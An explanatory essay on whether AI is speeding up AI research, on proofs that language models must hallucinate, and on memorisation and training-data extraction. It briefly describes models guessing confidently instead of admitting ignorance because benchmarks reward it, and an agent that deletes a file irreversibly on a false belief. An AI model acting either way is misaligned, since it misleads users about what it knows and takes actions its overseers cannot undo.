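The usual reference is *Algorithmic progress in language models*, in which Anson Ho and colleagues studied 231 models published between 2012 and 2023. They fitted a scaling law in which a model's effective size and effective amount of text grow every year, even if the actual amounts don't. They estimated that the computation needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, an efficiency gain of 2.8 times a year. The 90% interval is wide, from 2 to 22 months. They found no strong evidence that progress sped up drastically over the period. Computing budgets grew even faster than efficiency, doubling about every six months.

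Newer figures are hard to compare. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that three published halving times of 8, 6 and 7.5 months agree only by coincidence. It says the 8 and 6 are misleading estimates of how fast training costs fall. It says the 7.5 is for the cost of running a model, which falls mostly because companies train small models to imitate large ones that keep improving.

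Progress looks slower at small scale. Two analyses cited by METR (2026) found that the computation needed to match GPT-2, a small model from 2019, has fallen by a factor of only 1.6 to 1.7 a year, while the leading companies are rumoured to achieve gains of ten times a year. Some of this difference may be real, since Gundlach and colleagues found that the biggest improvements help mainly in large training runs.

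### A model of the feedback loop

Economists often describe research with a formula of this kind:

growth rate of A = c × R^m × A^(−b)

Here A is the efficiency of the algorithms, R is research effort, and c sets the overall speed. The exponent m is the return to extra effort. If m is 1, doubling the effort doubles the growth, but m is lower if researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent b measures how much harder progress becomes as the easy improvements run out.

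Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of hardware. In the simplest version, doubling the efficiency lets the same chips do twice as much research, so R rises in proportion to A. The formula becomes

growth rate of A = c × A^(m − b)

Growth speeds up as A rises if m is larger than b, and slows down if m is smaller. The table shows one case of each, with c chosen so that the first doubling of efficiency takes a year.

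| Doubling of efficiency | m = 1, b = 0.5 | m = 0.5, b = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 8.5 months | 17 months |
| Third | 6 months | 24 months |
| Fourth | 4.2 months | 34 months |
| Fifth | 3 months | 48 months |
| Total for ten doublings | 3.3 years | 75 years |

In the accelerating case, the doubling times add up to no more than 41 months, however many there are, so the formula gives infinite efficiency by then. The formula must stop holding before that point. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that growth can't become infinite unless the time for one cycle of the loop shrinks rapidly towards zero. If a company has to spend months training each new model before it can help with research, each cycle takes at least that long. Growth could still be faster than exponential for a while.

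The simple version also ignores the chips that researchers need for experiments. Better algorithms don't create more chips. If researchers and experiment chips matter equally, effort is

R = √(researchers × chips)

and with a fixed number of chips, R rises only with the square root of A. Growth then accelerates only if m is more than twice b. In the accelerating case in the table, m is exactly twice b, so efficiency would simply go on doubling once a year.

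### Estimating the ratio

Whether growth accelerates therefore depends on the ratio m/b, usually called r. It has to exceed 1 if AI labour can replace experiment chips, and 2 if the two matter equally. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a common way to estimate it:

r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of research effort

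If efficiency has grown at a steady rate, the formula implies that the rise in R^m exactly offset the fall in A^(−b).

As an illustration, suppose that a company doubles its research staff every year and quadruples its experiment chips. With equal weights, its research effort grows by √8, or 2.8 times a year. The estimates of algorithmic progress then give very different ratios:

| Efficiency gain per year | Basis | r |
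|---|---|---|
| 1.6 to 1.7 times | Matching GPT-2, since 2019 | 0.5 |
| 2.8 times | Ho and colleagues, 2012 to 2023 | 1.0 |
| 10 times | Rumours about leading companies | 2.2 |

Ho and colleagues' interval alone would allow values from about 0.4 to 4. In 2025, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought used a similar range, 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2.

These ratios are too high because they include gains that depend on scale, and a company with fixed hardware couldn't keep enlarging its training runs. In Davidson's hypothetical example, a company trains a model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. The 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the new model, so efficiency seems to have risen by a factor of 3.3. But if the company used the 2026 methods with only 10²⁵ operations, the 2025 methods might match the result with 2.5 × 10²⁵, so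 the gain would be a factor of 2.5.

Davidson considers this a small correction, because companies probably measure their progress every few months. In the example, it lowers r by about a quarter. That would hardly matter if r were 3, but it would lower Davidson and Houlden's median from 1.2, just above the lower threshold, to 0.9, just below it.

### The NanoGPT contest

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Contestants start with a model of 124 million weights and must reach a loss of 3.28 on a collection of web text, using eight H100 graphics chips. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold improvement. METR used Claude Code to help classify each record by how original the idea was and where it came from.

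Ideas that contestants took directly from papers or software libraries made training 6.7 times faster. Adapted ideas made it another 3.0 times faster, and ideas invented for the contest another 1.6 times. Fairly simple changes accounted for about 21-fold of the 31-fold gain. One contestant got a 30% speed-up mainly by switching to a newly released library. New ideas became more common over time, appearing in only one of the first 20 records but in a third of the later ones. The one early exception was Muon, a method for updating weights that developers later used in the large Chinese models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5.

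These data allow a crude estimate of r. If m is 1, the growth model makes efficiency proportional to total past effort raised to the power r. Suppose every record took the same effort. Since 77 to the power 0.79 is about 31, r is about 0.8, which is too low for acceleration. But the first record built on years of earlier research. If that research was worth as much as ten records, total effort grew only 8.6-fold during the contest, and r is 1.6. Whether the estimate is above the threshold therefore depends on how much earlier research is counted.

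The contest also leaves out much of the research effort. It records only the ideas that worked, and much of the work behind them was done elsewhere, for papers that contestants borrowed from. Training time also falls when someone programs the chips better, even if the amount of computation stays the same. Techniques that help a model this small may not help one a thousand times larger.

AI agents shared credit for four of the 77 records. None involved a deep idea, but most human records from the same period didn't either. One of the agents found that the compiled code had been ignoring a setting, a bug that people had missed for months. METR couldn't tell how closely people had guided the agents, how often the agents had failed or how much computing power the agents had used.

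### The case for a weak loop

Naam (2026) estimates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the feedback loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. At a fifth of the necessary strength, a 10% improvement in AI leads to a further 2%, then 0.4%, and so on, for a total of 12.5%. AI doing AI research would then add to progress without causing an intelligence explosion.

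Naam argues that ideas get harder to find, so keeping up the pace of progress takes exponentially more resources, and better AI may be necessary just to prevent a slowdown. Scaling laws seem to support this. With DeepMind's exponents, ten times the computation removes only about 30% of the avoidable loss.

But the growth model depends on two quantities that a graph of loss against computing power doesn't show: how much research effort it takes to double efficiency, and how much more research the improved model can then do. A small fall in loss could turn an assistant that needs constant supervision into one that runs its own experiments, and the graph wouldn't show how much that change was worth.

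Naam's multiple of five to ten comes from a model of the whole loop, so this objection doesn't refute it, but the multiple depends on numbers that nobody knows well. Two researchers who co-wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* say in a piece for METR (2026) that the most uncertain link is how much a better model speeds up algorithmic progress. They describe their choice of numbers as a loose first draft and can't rule out a long, rapid acceleration. Naam also acknowledges that the estimate could be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

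Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* bases its scepticism on friction within research. It predicts that as a company adds agents and computing power, more of the work will be lost or repeated, which would mean a lower m in the growth model.

Leading companies still use a version of the transformer after nine years of intense research, which can also look like a sign of diminishing returns. Ho and colleagues suggest that the transformer may have been a pivotal invention and that later advances have mattered less. The NanoGPT record weakens this argument, because contestants made training 31 times faster while keeping the transformer, and an architecture that lasts can still have many parts that people keep improving.

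### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best direct evidence on the loop comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use.

METR's main measure was AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave 1.4, either because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because other companies tune their models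 more closely to benchmarks. METR estimated that progress on well-specified tasks had become about twice as fast, but wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

METR is confident that faster growth in training computation didn't cause the speed-up. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors probably contributed in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

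Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR says much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations.

Doubling overall progress would take a much larger increase in research labour. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, calculates that algorithms would have to improve two to three times as fast, because growth in training computation also contributes to progress and hasn't sped up. If researchers and experiment chips matter equally, labour would have to increase by the square of that, or four to nine times. Cotra estimates about ten times, because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report that AI makes them about twelve times as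 productive.

This labour would have to keep multiplying just to hold the new pace. In the example above, where staff double and chips quadruple each year, research effort grows 2.8-fold a year. Permanently doubling the growth rate of efficiency requires effort to grow eightfold a year. If chips still only quadruple, labour has to grow 16-fold. Hiring only doubles it, so each year AI would have to make each researcher eight times as productive as the year before.

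The company's surveys do show growth of roughly that size. In February 2026, Anthropic's researchers reported a median twofold gain from Claude Opus 4.6. But Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, gives good reasons to distrust such numbers. An earlier METR study found that software engineers greatly overestimate how much AI helps them. In the spring, staff reported a fourfold gain from Anthropic's next model, Mythos, but Ryan Greenblatt estimated the true factor at about 1.6, which would speed up overall progress by only about 20%.

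OpenAI's internal data also suggest a smaller effect. Grendel1209 (2026), in *Grendel1209's Shortform*, notes that OpenAI researchers' use of AI output rose about tenfold between July and November, and code per contributor about eightfold, while the number of experiments per researcher hardly grew. OpenAI's models aren't far behind Anthropic's, so if Anthropic had sped up twofold, OpenAI should show a visible speed-up too. A shortage of chips could explain why the number of experiments hardly grew, and researchers may be choosing better experiments. But if chips already limit research this much, extra AI labour will bring diminishing gains.

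### One speed-up per company

If nostalgebraist is right, large-scale reinforcement learning caused both OpenAI's speed-up in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025. Nobody attributed OpenAI's speed-up to AI research agents, which were still too weak. If agents had then caused a second speed-up, the best models overall should now be improving four times as fast as before 2024, but each company's rate has doubled only once.

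This explanation fits the public scores well and needs only one cause. It is also consistent with METR's view that factors other than AI contributed to the start of Anthropic's acceleration. The remaining disagreement is about what has sustained the faster pace since then, and METR's evidence on that point is mostly redacted. One Anthropic researcher quoted in the assessment also favours a cause other than AI, but that cause is redacted.

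AECI scores alone can't settle the question. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that the data also fit well with a sudden jump at the release of Mythos, followed by a slope 1.6 times as steep as before. Mythos cost about five times as much to use as earlier models, which suggested to Todd that it was about five times larger. A jump from one unusually large model wouldn't repeat every few months. dprkay guesses that progress ran at about 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026 and reached twice the old rate only recently.

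The two explanations have different implications for the growth model. Davidson argues in *Updates from METR report* (2026) that if extra AI labour did double the pace without more chips, the strongest claims about chip shortages are wrong, though a shortage could still slow progress later. If reinforcement learning caused the speed-up, it is no longer evidence against those claims. But in that case, research effort produced more progress than expected, which also favours a higher r. Davidson thinks the evidence could still go either way.

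Forecasts based on the reinforcement learning explanation may also be wrong. Early in 2026, *METR Time Horizons* gave a slowdown in 2026–27 as its best guess, but said AI might speed up research enough to prevent one. By November, METR's time horizons were still growing about tenfold a year.

Anthropic's scores should rise at an increasing rate in 2027 if better AI is speeding up AI research. If there was only a single change of method, they should rise at a roughly steady rate, or level off as the gains run out. The newest score is 186.3, for an internal model that Anthropic mentioned on 4 December. Lifland (2026), in *Seth Lifland's Shortform*, compares it with 179.4 for Claude Fable 5.2, the best public model. At METR's fitted slope of about 29 points a year, that gap equals just under three months of progress, which is too short to show whether the rate is increasing.

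## Proofs that language models must hallucinate

Several papers claim to prove that every language model must hallucinate. If they are right, faster research would not remove this fault. A hallucination is a false answer that reads as fluently as a true one. For example, in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

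The best-known proof comes from the theory of computation and has almost no bearing on practice. A statistical argument is more useful because it shows what kind of fact models are likely to get wrong.

### A truth built to defeat every model

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, adapted a method that Georg Cantor used in the nineteenth century to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. List all the models and all the possible questions. Then define the correct answer to question 1 as something other than model 1's answer, the correct answer to question 2 as something other than model 2's answer, and so on. Every model on the list now gets at least one question wrong. With three models, it looks like this:

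| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | **yes** | no | yes |
| Model B | no | **yes** | yes |
| Model C | no | no | **no** |
| Correct answer, by definition | no | no | yes |

Each model makes one error, shown in bold. A fourth model that copied the bottom row would get all three questions right, but the construction would then add a fourth question and define its answer as the opposite of that model's answer. The list of models can be infinite and can include every stage of every model's training, so more data or a better architecture doesn't help.

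The theorem is sound, but its "correct" answers are invented. If we list the same models in the order C, A, B, the correct answer to question 1 changes from no to yes, whereas real facts don't depend on the order of a list. Xu and colleagues apply the result to real models because they consider their formal world part of the real one. But the proof shows only that no model is right in every world a mathematician could define, and it gives no error rate for the questions people ask. It also applies to any ordinary program that always gives an answer, including tax software and autopilots, and people generally don't see it as a reason to stop using them.

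### Checking the 2025 version

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) restates this argument in a survey of five limits. The other four concern long prompts, reasoning, document retrieval, and combining text with images. Mohsin, Umer and colleagues also claim to prove that every model gets infinitely many questions wrong, but that proof contains a mistake.

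Numbering models and questions from 0, they define the correct answer to question k as the opposite of the answer from model number

k mod (k + 1)

which is the remainder when k is divided by k + 1. Since k is smaller than k + 1, the remainder is always k. Question 5 contradicts model 5, question 6 contradicts model 6, and the construction never returns to an earlier model. It therefore guarantees only one error per model, which the previous theorem already did.

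The error is easy to repair. If successive questions contradict models 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 2, 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on, every model is contradicted infinitely often. Xu and colleagues had their own valid proof, in which the correct answer to question i differs from the answers of all the models up to number i. Their proof needs an unlimited supply of possible answers, whereas the repaired sequence also works for yes-or-no questions.

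Mohsin and colleagues also use the halting problem, the task of determining whether a given computer program will ever finish. Here the correct answers are real facts about programs. Suppose a model answered yes or no for every program and made only finitely many mistakes. Adding a table of corrections would produce a program that solves the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936. So any model that always answers yes or no must make infinitely many mistakes. The argument doesn't apply to a model that can also answer "I can't tell".

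Another of their theorems concerns ordinary facts, and it is wrong as stated. It says that learning m unrelated yes-or-no facts takes at least on the order of

(m/ε²) × ln(m/δ)

examples, where ε is the acceptable error rate and δ the acceptable chance of missing that target. For a million facts, with ε and δ both at 1%, this comes to about 184 billion examples. The proof takes a formula for how many examples are enough and treats it as the number required. A program that stores every fact it sees needs to see each one only once. If all the facts are equally common, about 18 million random examples give it a 99% chance of seeing every one. Rare facts would take longer, but the theorem doesn't show that they need more text than anyone could collect.

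### Errors can be infinite in number and still rare

In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) accept that a model may fail on infinitely many questions, but point out that people may almost never ask them. Suppose users ask question 1 half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth of the time, and so on. A model that answers only the first 20 questions correctly would fail on infinitely many questions, but only about once in a million uses.

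They also prove that enough correct training examples can make the error rate as low as anyone likes, whatever the correct answers are. Their proof uses a program that memorises question-and-answer pairs and returns a blank for anything new. This would be impractical for a chatbot, because an alphabet of 30 characters gives about 3.5 × 10²⁹ possible strings of just 20 characters. Suzuki and colleagues say they intend the result only as a rebuttal. They argue that if a model hallucinates often, the cause is its data or its algorithm, and the diagonal argument doesn't explain it.

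### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, derived an actual error rate. It applies to arbitrary facts, which nobody can work out from other facts, such as a stranger's birthday or what someone had for lunch last Tuesday. It also assumes that the model is calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match real frequencies. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. The argument runs as follows:

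1. Take all the statements of such facts in the training text, and let M be the share whose fact appears exactly once.
2. By an estimate that goes back to Turing, M is also roughly the chance that the next statement from the same source contains a fact missing from the training text. If many facts have come up only once, many others probably haven't come up yet.
3. A calibrated model therefore gives a total probability of about M to statements it has never seen.
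4. It can't tell which of these are true, and far more of them are false. For each person there are 364 wrong birthdays and one right one. Nearly all of that probability therefore goes to false statements.

The hallucination rate is then at least M minus the model's miscalibration and some small corrections. Pretraining tends to produce calibrated models. If a model gave some group of statements too much probability, scaling that probability down would lower the loss, so gradient descent tends to correct the imbalance.

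Suppose the training text states a birthday 100 million times. Of these statements, 20 million are about people whose birthday appears once, and the other 80 million are about 8 million people whose birthdays appear ten times each. M is 20%. The 2025 version of the theorem, which Kalai and colleagues extended to cover questions and "I don't know" answers, gives

error rate ≥ M − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − miscalibration

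where N is the number of statements. For a perfectly calibrated model this is 20% − 0.5% − 1.5%, or about 18%. The same theorem shows that some calibrated model would get no more than about 20.1% wrong, so the bound is tight. It does need a lot of text. With only 10,000 statements, the third term would be 90 percentage points and the bound would be useless.

The expected errors are about people who don't appear in the training text at all, and the facts that appear once only help to estimate how often such people will come up. The model may have memorised the birthdays of the 20 million people who appear once. The estimate also assumes that users ask about people as often as the training text mentions them.

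GPT-4's errors fit the argument. Mohsin and colleagues report that its statements about people with fewer than ten Wikipedia page views a day were accurate less than 40% of the time, compared with more than 90% for very popular subjects. But the theorem doesn't cover arithmetic, which follows rules, or facts that appear many times in the training data. Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for models to invent book and article titles, because most publications appear in several places.

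Kalai and Vempala warn against concluding that hallucination is inevitable, because a developer can give up calibration after pretraining. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, deliberately miscalibrated a model by concentrating its probability on facts it had learned well, which reduced hallucination. Kalai and colleagues describe an even simpler solution that never hallucinates but isn't very useful. It is a program that uses a calculator and a list of known answers, and otherwise replies "I don't know".

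Some hallucinations come from a poor method rather than missing facts. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 gave two or three as the number of Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which has one. The company's reasoning model R1 spells the word out letter by letter and counts correctly. A better method can eliminate such errors, but reasoning cannot supply a missing fact, such as a person's birthday.

### Why models guess

Later training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage it. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know", so even a wild guess had a higher expected score on them than admitting ignorance.

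They propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question and taking off t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A model that is right with probability p then expects to score

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

by answering, which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions and has a 25% chance of guessing each of the others. If it always answers, it gets 70 right and 30 wrong.

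| Confidence threshold | Penalty for a wrong answer | Score if it always answers | Score if it leaves 40 blank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 70 | 60 |
| 50% | 1 | 40 | 60 |
| 75% | 3 | −20 | 60 |
| 90% | 9 | −200 | 60 |

The paper gives the penalty at 75% as 2, but its own formula gives 3.

Public benchmarks can't fully explain why models hallucinate, because companies choose their own training rewards. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) tested giving models some reward for saying "I don't know" during reinforcement learning. A moderate reward substantially reduced wrong answers without severely reducing accuracy, particularly in larger models.

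OpenAI's results on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, show how much abstaining can reduce false answers. According to The Day After AI's *ChatGPT 5.1 vs Rivals*, the small reasoning model gpt-5-thinking-mini gave false answers to about 26% of the questions, and the older o4-mini to about 75%. OpenAI's own breakdown shows that the two models answered similar shares correctly, 22% for gpt-5-thinking-mini and 24% for o4-mini, but gpt-5-thinking-mini declined to answer about half the questions, while o4-mini almost never declined.

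### How often current models hallucinate

Rates are much lower in everyday use than on tests made of hard questions. AIgazine reports OpenAI's results for thousands of prompts that resemble real ChatGPT conversations, with an AI grader checking the answers:

| Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with at least one major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% |
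| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% |

The 2026 models don't show steady improvement either. In June, Anthropic said Claude Sonnet 5 hallucinated markedly less than Sonnet 4.6. In July, it found a "surprising number" of cases in which Claude Opus 5 stated an answer confidently when it was unsure. Anthropic also reports that Mythos 5.1 declines to answer factual questions from memory less often than Mythos 5 did. It gives more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score is slightly lower. Part of the change between versions therefore reflects how willing a model is to guess, which developers can adjust.

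Search can supply the missing facts, and Kalai and colleagues cite several studies in which it reduced hallucination. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the diagonal theorem no longer applies to a model that gets outside information. But when a search finds nothing, the usual grading still rewards a guess.

A model can also misreport a document it has been given. CodingFleet reports a 12.0% hallucination rate for Claude Opus 4.7 on the software company Vectara's test, in which models summarise documents about subjects such as law and medicine. The same model scores a strong 26.2 on AA-Omniscience, a knowledge test that subtracts points for wrong answers but not for abstaining. Good judgement about when to abstain therefore doesn't guarantee faithful summaries. No theorem shows that models must make these summary errors. Kalai and Vempala note that if someone can detect such an error by comparing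 the output with the source, a filter can remove it.

### A ceiling that depends on the task

The proofs by Xu and Mohsin establish that failures exist without estimating how many to expect, as Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, points out. Majumdar's July paper instead defines a ceiling for each task:

R* = I(X; Y)/H(Y)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the correct output before anyone sees the input, and I(X; Y) is the part that the input removes. Suppose a patient has one of eight equally likely diseases. That is 3 bits of uncertainty, because three yes-or-no questions would identify the disease. If the doctor's notes narrow the choice to two, they supply 2 bits, and the ceiling is 2/3. No model, however large, can do better than guess between those two. A blood test that distinguishes them supplies the last bit and raises the ceiling to 1.

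Majumdar divides the gap below 1 into a part that more information could close, as in this example, and a part that reflects taste or judgement. Searching, using a tool or asking a question can reduce the first part, but nothing can reduce the second. The ceiling is not a hallucination rate, though. A request for a poem has many good answers, so its ceiling is low even if no answer contains a false statement. A model at the ceiling can also avoid a false diagnosis by naming both diseases and requesting the test.

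### What the proofs predicted about progress

The proofs gave little reason to expect AI progress to slow. The diagonal argument isn't about the questions people ask. The statistical argument covers real models after pretraining, and the errors it predicts are common enough for users to notice. But searching for an answer or declining to give one is fairly easy, and most recent progress hasn't depended on recalling rare facts. Mathematics advanced quickly even though models still wrote false proofs, because the proof checker Lean could reject them.

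The statistical argument was more useful for predicting which errors would persist. The stronger claim by Mohsin and colleagues that "LLM failures scale with capability" fits the evidence poorly. GPT-5.2 made fewer errors than GPT-5, and *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, an August 2026 article, describes Claude Opus 5 as more prone to hallucination than Fable 5, which does better on factual questions.

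### Safeguards in medicine, law and autonomous agents

In medicine, the statistical argument supports looking up rare facts, such as the dose of a seldom-used drug, instead of relying on a model's memory. The grading formula can also help set how confident a model should be before it answers. If a hospital considers a wrong answer nine times as harmful as a right one is useful, the model should answer only when it is more than 90% likely to be right. This works only if the model's confidence matches its accuracy, which the hospital would have to test on its own cases. Staff also need to check summaries of patient records against the originals, since a model can make errors even when it has the right document.

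Kalai and Vempala mention lawyers who paid a $5,000 fine for submitting research that cited invented cases. A program can easily check whether each cited case exists in a legal database. That won't catch a real case that the model has misdescribed, so someone still has to read the decision. These checks would make sense even without an impossibility theorem, because the errors are common enough and the checks take little effort.

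Xu and colleagues conclude that language models shouldn't make safety-critical decisions autonomously without outside aids such as human control, knowledge bases or programmed restrictions. The advice is reasonable, but measured error rates support it better than the diagonal argument does. An agent can act on a false answer before anyone reads it, for example by deleting the only copy of a file that it has wrongly identified as a duplicate. Requiring approval for irreversible actions and checking the work at intervals both limit the damage. Majumdar expects interval checks to be most effective for tasks like programming, where they can catch many errors soon after they occur. Developers could also reward an agent for stopping to report that it can't finish. SWE-bench, a widely used test of programming agents, was among the nine benchmarks that gave no credit for this.

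## Why learning requires memorisation, and what that means for privacy

A language model may make up an answer about a fact that appeared only once in its training text. It may also memorise the fact and repeat it to a stranger, which is a privacy problem if the fact is someone's phone number. Vitaly Feldman, then at Google, proved that for some kinds of data, a learner that does not memorise single examples must lose accuracy.

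### Feldman's theorem

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, defined memorisation by comparing two training runs, one with a particular example and one without it:

memorisation = P(correct label, trained with the example) − P(correct label, trained without it)

"Correct" here means matching the label recorded in the data. If a network gives a photograph its recorded label 95% of the time when trained on it, but only 10% of the time when trained without it, the score is the difference, 0.85. The network could not reliably infer the label from the other photographs, so it must have memorised it.

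Suppose a network learns from 1,000 labelled photographs whether mushrooms are edible. Mushrooms come in many subtypes, and learning about one doesn't help the network classify another. It therefore has to guess at random for any subtype it hasn't learned.

| | Uncommon subtypes | Very rare subtypes |
|---|---|---|
| Number of subtypes | 500 | 500,000 |
| Frequency of each | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
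| Expected to appear exactly once in the photographs | 184 | 500 |
| Accuracy gained by memorising one | 0.05 points | 0.00005 points |
| Accuracy gained by memorising all of them | 9.2 points | 0.025 points |

A single photograph doesn't show whether its subtype is uncommon or very rare. The network therefore has to memorise all 684 photographs to gain the 9.2 points, although 500 of them contribute almost nothing.

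Feldman's theorem gives the cost of not doing so:

expected error ≥ lowest possible error + τ₁ × (expected number of single examples the model gets wrong)

Here τ₁ is the average frequency of a subtype that appeared exactly once in training, which is 0.027% in the mushroom example. A network that guesses gets about 342 of the 684 photographs wrong, and 342 × 0.027% is again 9.2 points.

Feldman also calculated how much error a model adds by not memorising when subtypes follow a Zipf distribution, in which the second most common subtype is half as frequent as the first, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. With 50,000 subtypes, 50,000 examples and ten possible labels, about 17% of the examples are the only one of their subtype. Failing to memorise them adds about 7 percentage points to an unavoidable error of 15%.

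The theorem matters only if many subtypes have a frequency of around 1 in n, where n is the number of examples. With 10,000 mushroom photographs instead of 1,000, nearly all the uncommon subtypes would appear several times, and ignoring single examples would worsen results by about 0.3 points instead of 9.2. A Zipf distribution, however, always has rarer subtypes, so a larger collection brings new ones into the range where memorising helps.

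### Removing the memorised images

In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) tested the theory on photographs. Calculating every memorisation score directly would have taken millions of training runs, so they trained thousands of networks, each on a random 70% of the images. They then compared the networks trained on a given image with those trained without it.

About 32% of the ImageNet training photographs had a memorisation score of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered accuracy by about 3.4 points, compared with 2.6 points when the same number were removed at random. The memorised images were a mixture of unusual views and labelling mistakes, as the theory predicts.

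The difference of 0.8 points is small, but a second experiment gives stronger evidence. In CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories, Feldman and Zhang looked for memorised training images that each had a large effect on a particular test image. Removing them lowered accuracy from 76.06% to 73.52% overall, and from 72.14% to 45.38% on the 888 affected test images. Those 888 images account for nearly all of the overall drop, so memorising an image mainly helped with test images that closely resembled it.

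The strongest effects nearly always involved near-duplicates or photographs from the same series, which reflect a flaw in the data collection. But more than 80% of the effects were weaker, and most of those came from images that looked alike without sharing a source. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) reported the first such test on language tasks, and found that removing the most memorised examples again did more harm than removing random ones.

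### Tasks that force a model to store irrelevant details

Feldman's theorem concerns labels, and a network could memorise that a photograph shows an edible mushroom without storing the face of the person holding the mushroom. Brown, Bun and colleagues proved in *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* (2020) that in some tasks an accurate model has to store nearly everything about many of its training examples, including irrelevant details.

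Suppose a medical record has 20 yes-or-no entries, and five of them identify a rare disease. A learner that has seen one patient with the disease can't tell which five matter, so it has to keep all 20 to recognise the next patient. A second patient with the disease will differ from the first on about half of the 15 irrelevant entries, which the learner can then discard. A third patient lets it discard about half of the rest.

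Brown and colleagues proved that any model with nearly the best possible accuracy, trained on n examples of d bits each, must contain information about those examples that grows in proportion to n × d. This holds for every learning algorithm, so a better architecture can't remove the need to memorise, but more data can. A learner that has seen many patients with each disease, for example, needs a much smaller model. Brown and colleagues also point out that the examples a learner must store, unique members of small groups, are the ones most likely to be sensitive.

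The proof assumes that the groups are independent of each other, which Brown and colleagues call a significant simplification for language. It also doesn't show that anyone could extract the stored information, although their experiments recovered single examples from small classifiers trained on artificial data. According to a 2025 survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, it is unclear whether such results carry over to typical datasets. El-Mhamdi and colleagues later used similar features of data in a broader argument about safety, which the next section covers.

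### Text recovered from language models

In December 2020, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues reported recovering hundreds of training passages from GPT-2, some containing names and contact details. In 2022, Carlini's group found that larger models reproduce more of their training data. On a sample skewed towards repeated passages, a model with ten times as many weights reproduced about 19 percentage points more of the sample. Repetition has an even larger effect. Nikhil Kandpal and colleagues found in the same year that models produced a passage appearing ten times in the training data about 1,000 times as often as one appearing once.

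Later work recovered nearly whole books. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models on 200 books. Most models had not memorised most books, but Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised the first Harry Potter novel almost word for word. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports the near-complete recovery of that novel and George Orwell's *1984* from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a commercial model with safeguards. The study tested only 14 books, too few to establish how common this is. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) mentions an argument that some estimates of memorisation are too high because the prompts contained hints.

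Models learn the recovered books because their text is common, which Feldman's theorem doesn't explain. If a novel appears on a thousand websites, removing one copy changes nothing, so by Feldman's definition the model hasn't memorised that copy. The theorem better explains a different danger, that a model will retain a detail about a private person from one or two pages. Researchers have found both kinds of memorisation, but the evidence is much stronger for heavily repeated text.

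### How much a model can store

*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measured the capacity of GPT-style models by training them on random data, which contains no patterns to learn. The models stored at most about 3.6 bits per weight. When trained on real text, they memorised until they reached this limit, then began to generalise, and their memorisation of individual passages fell.

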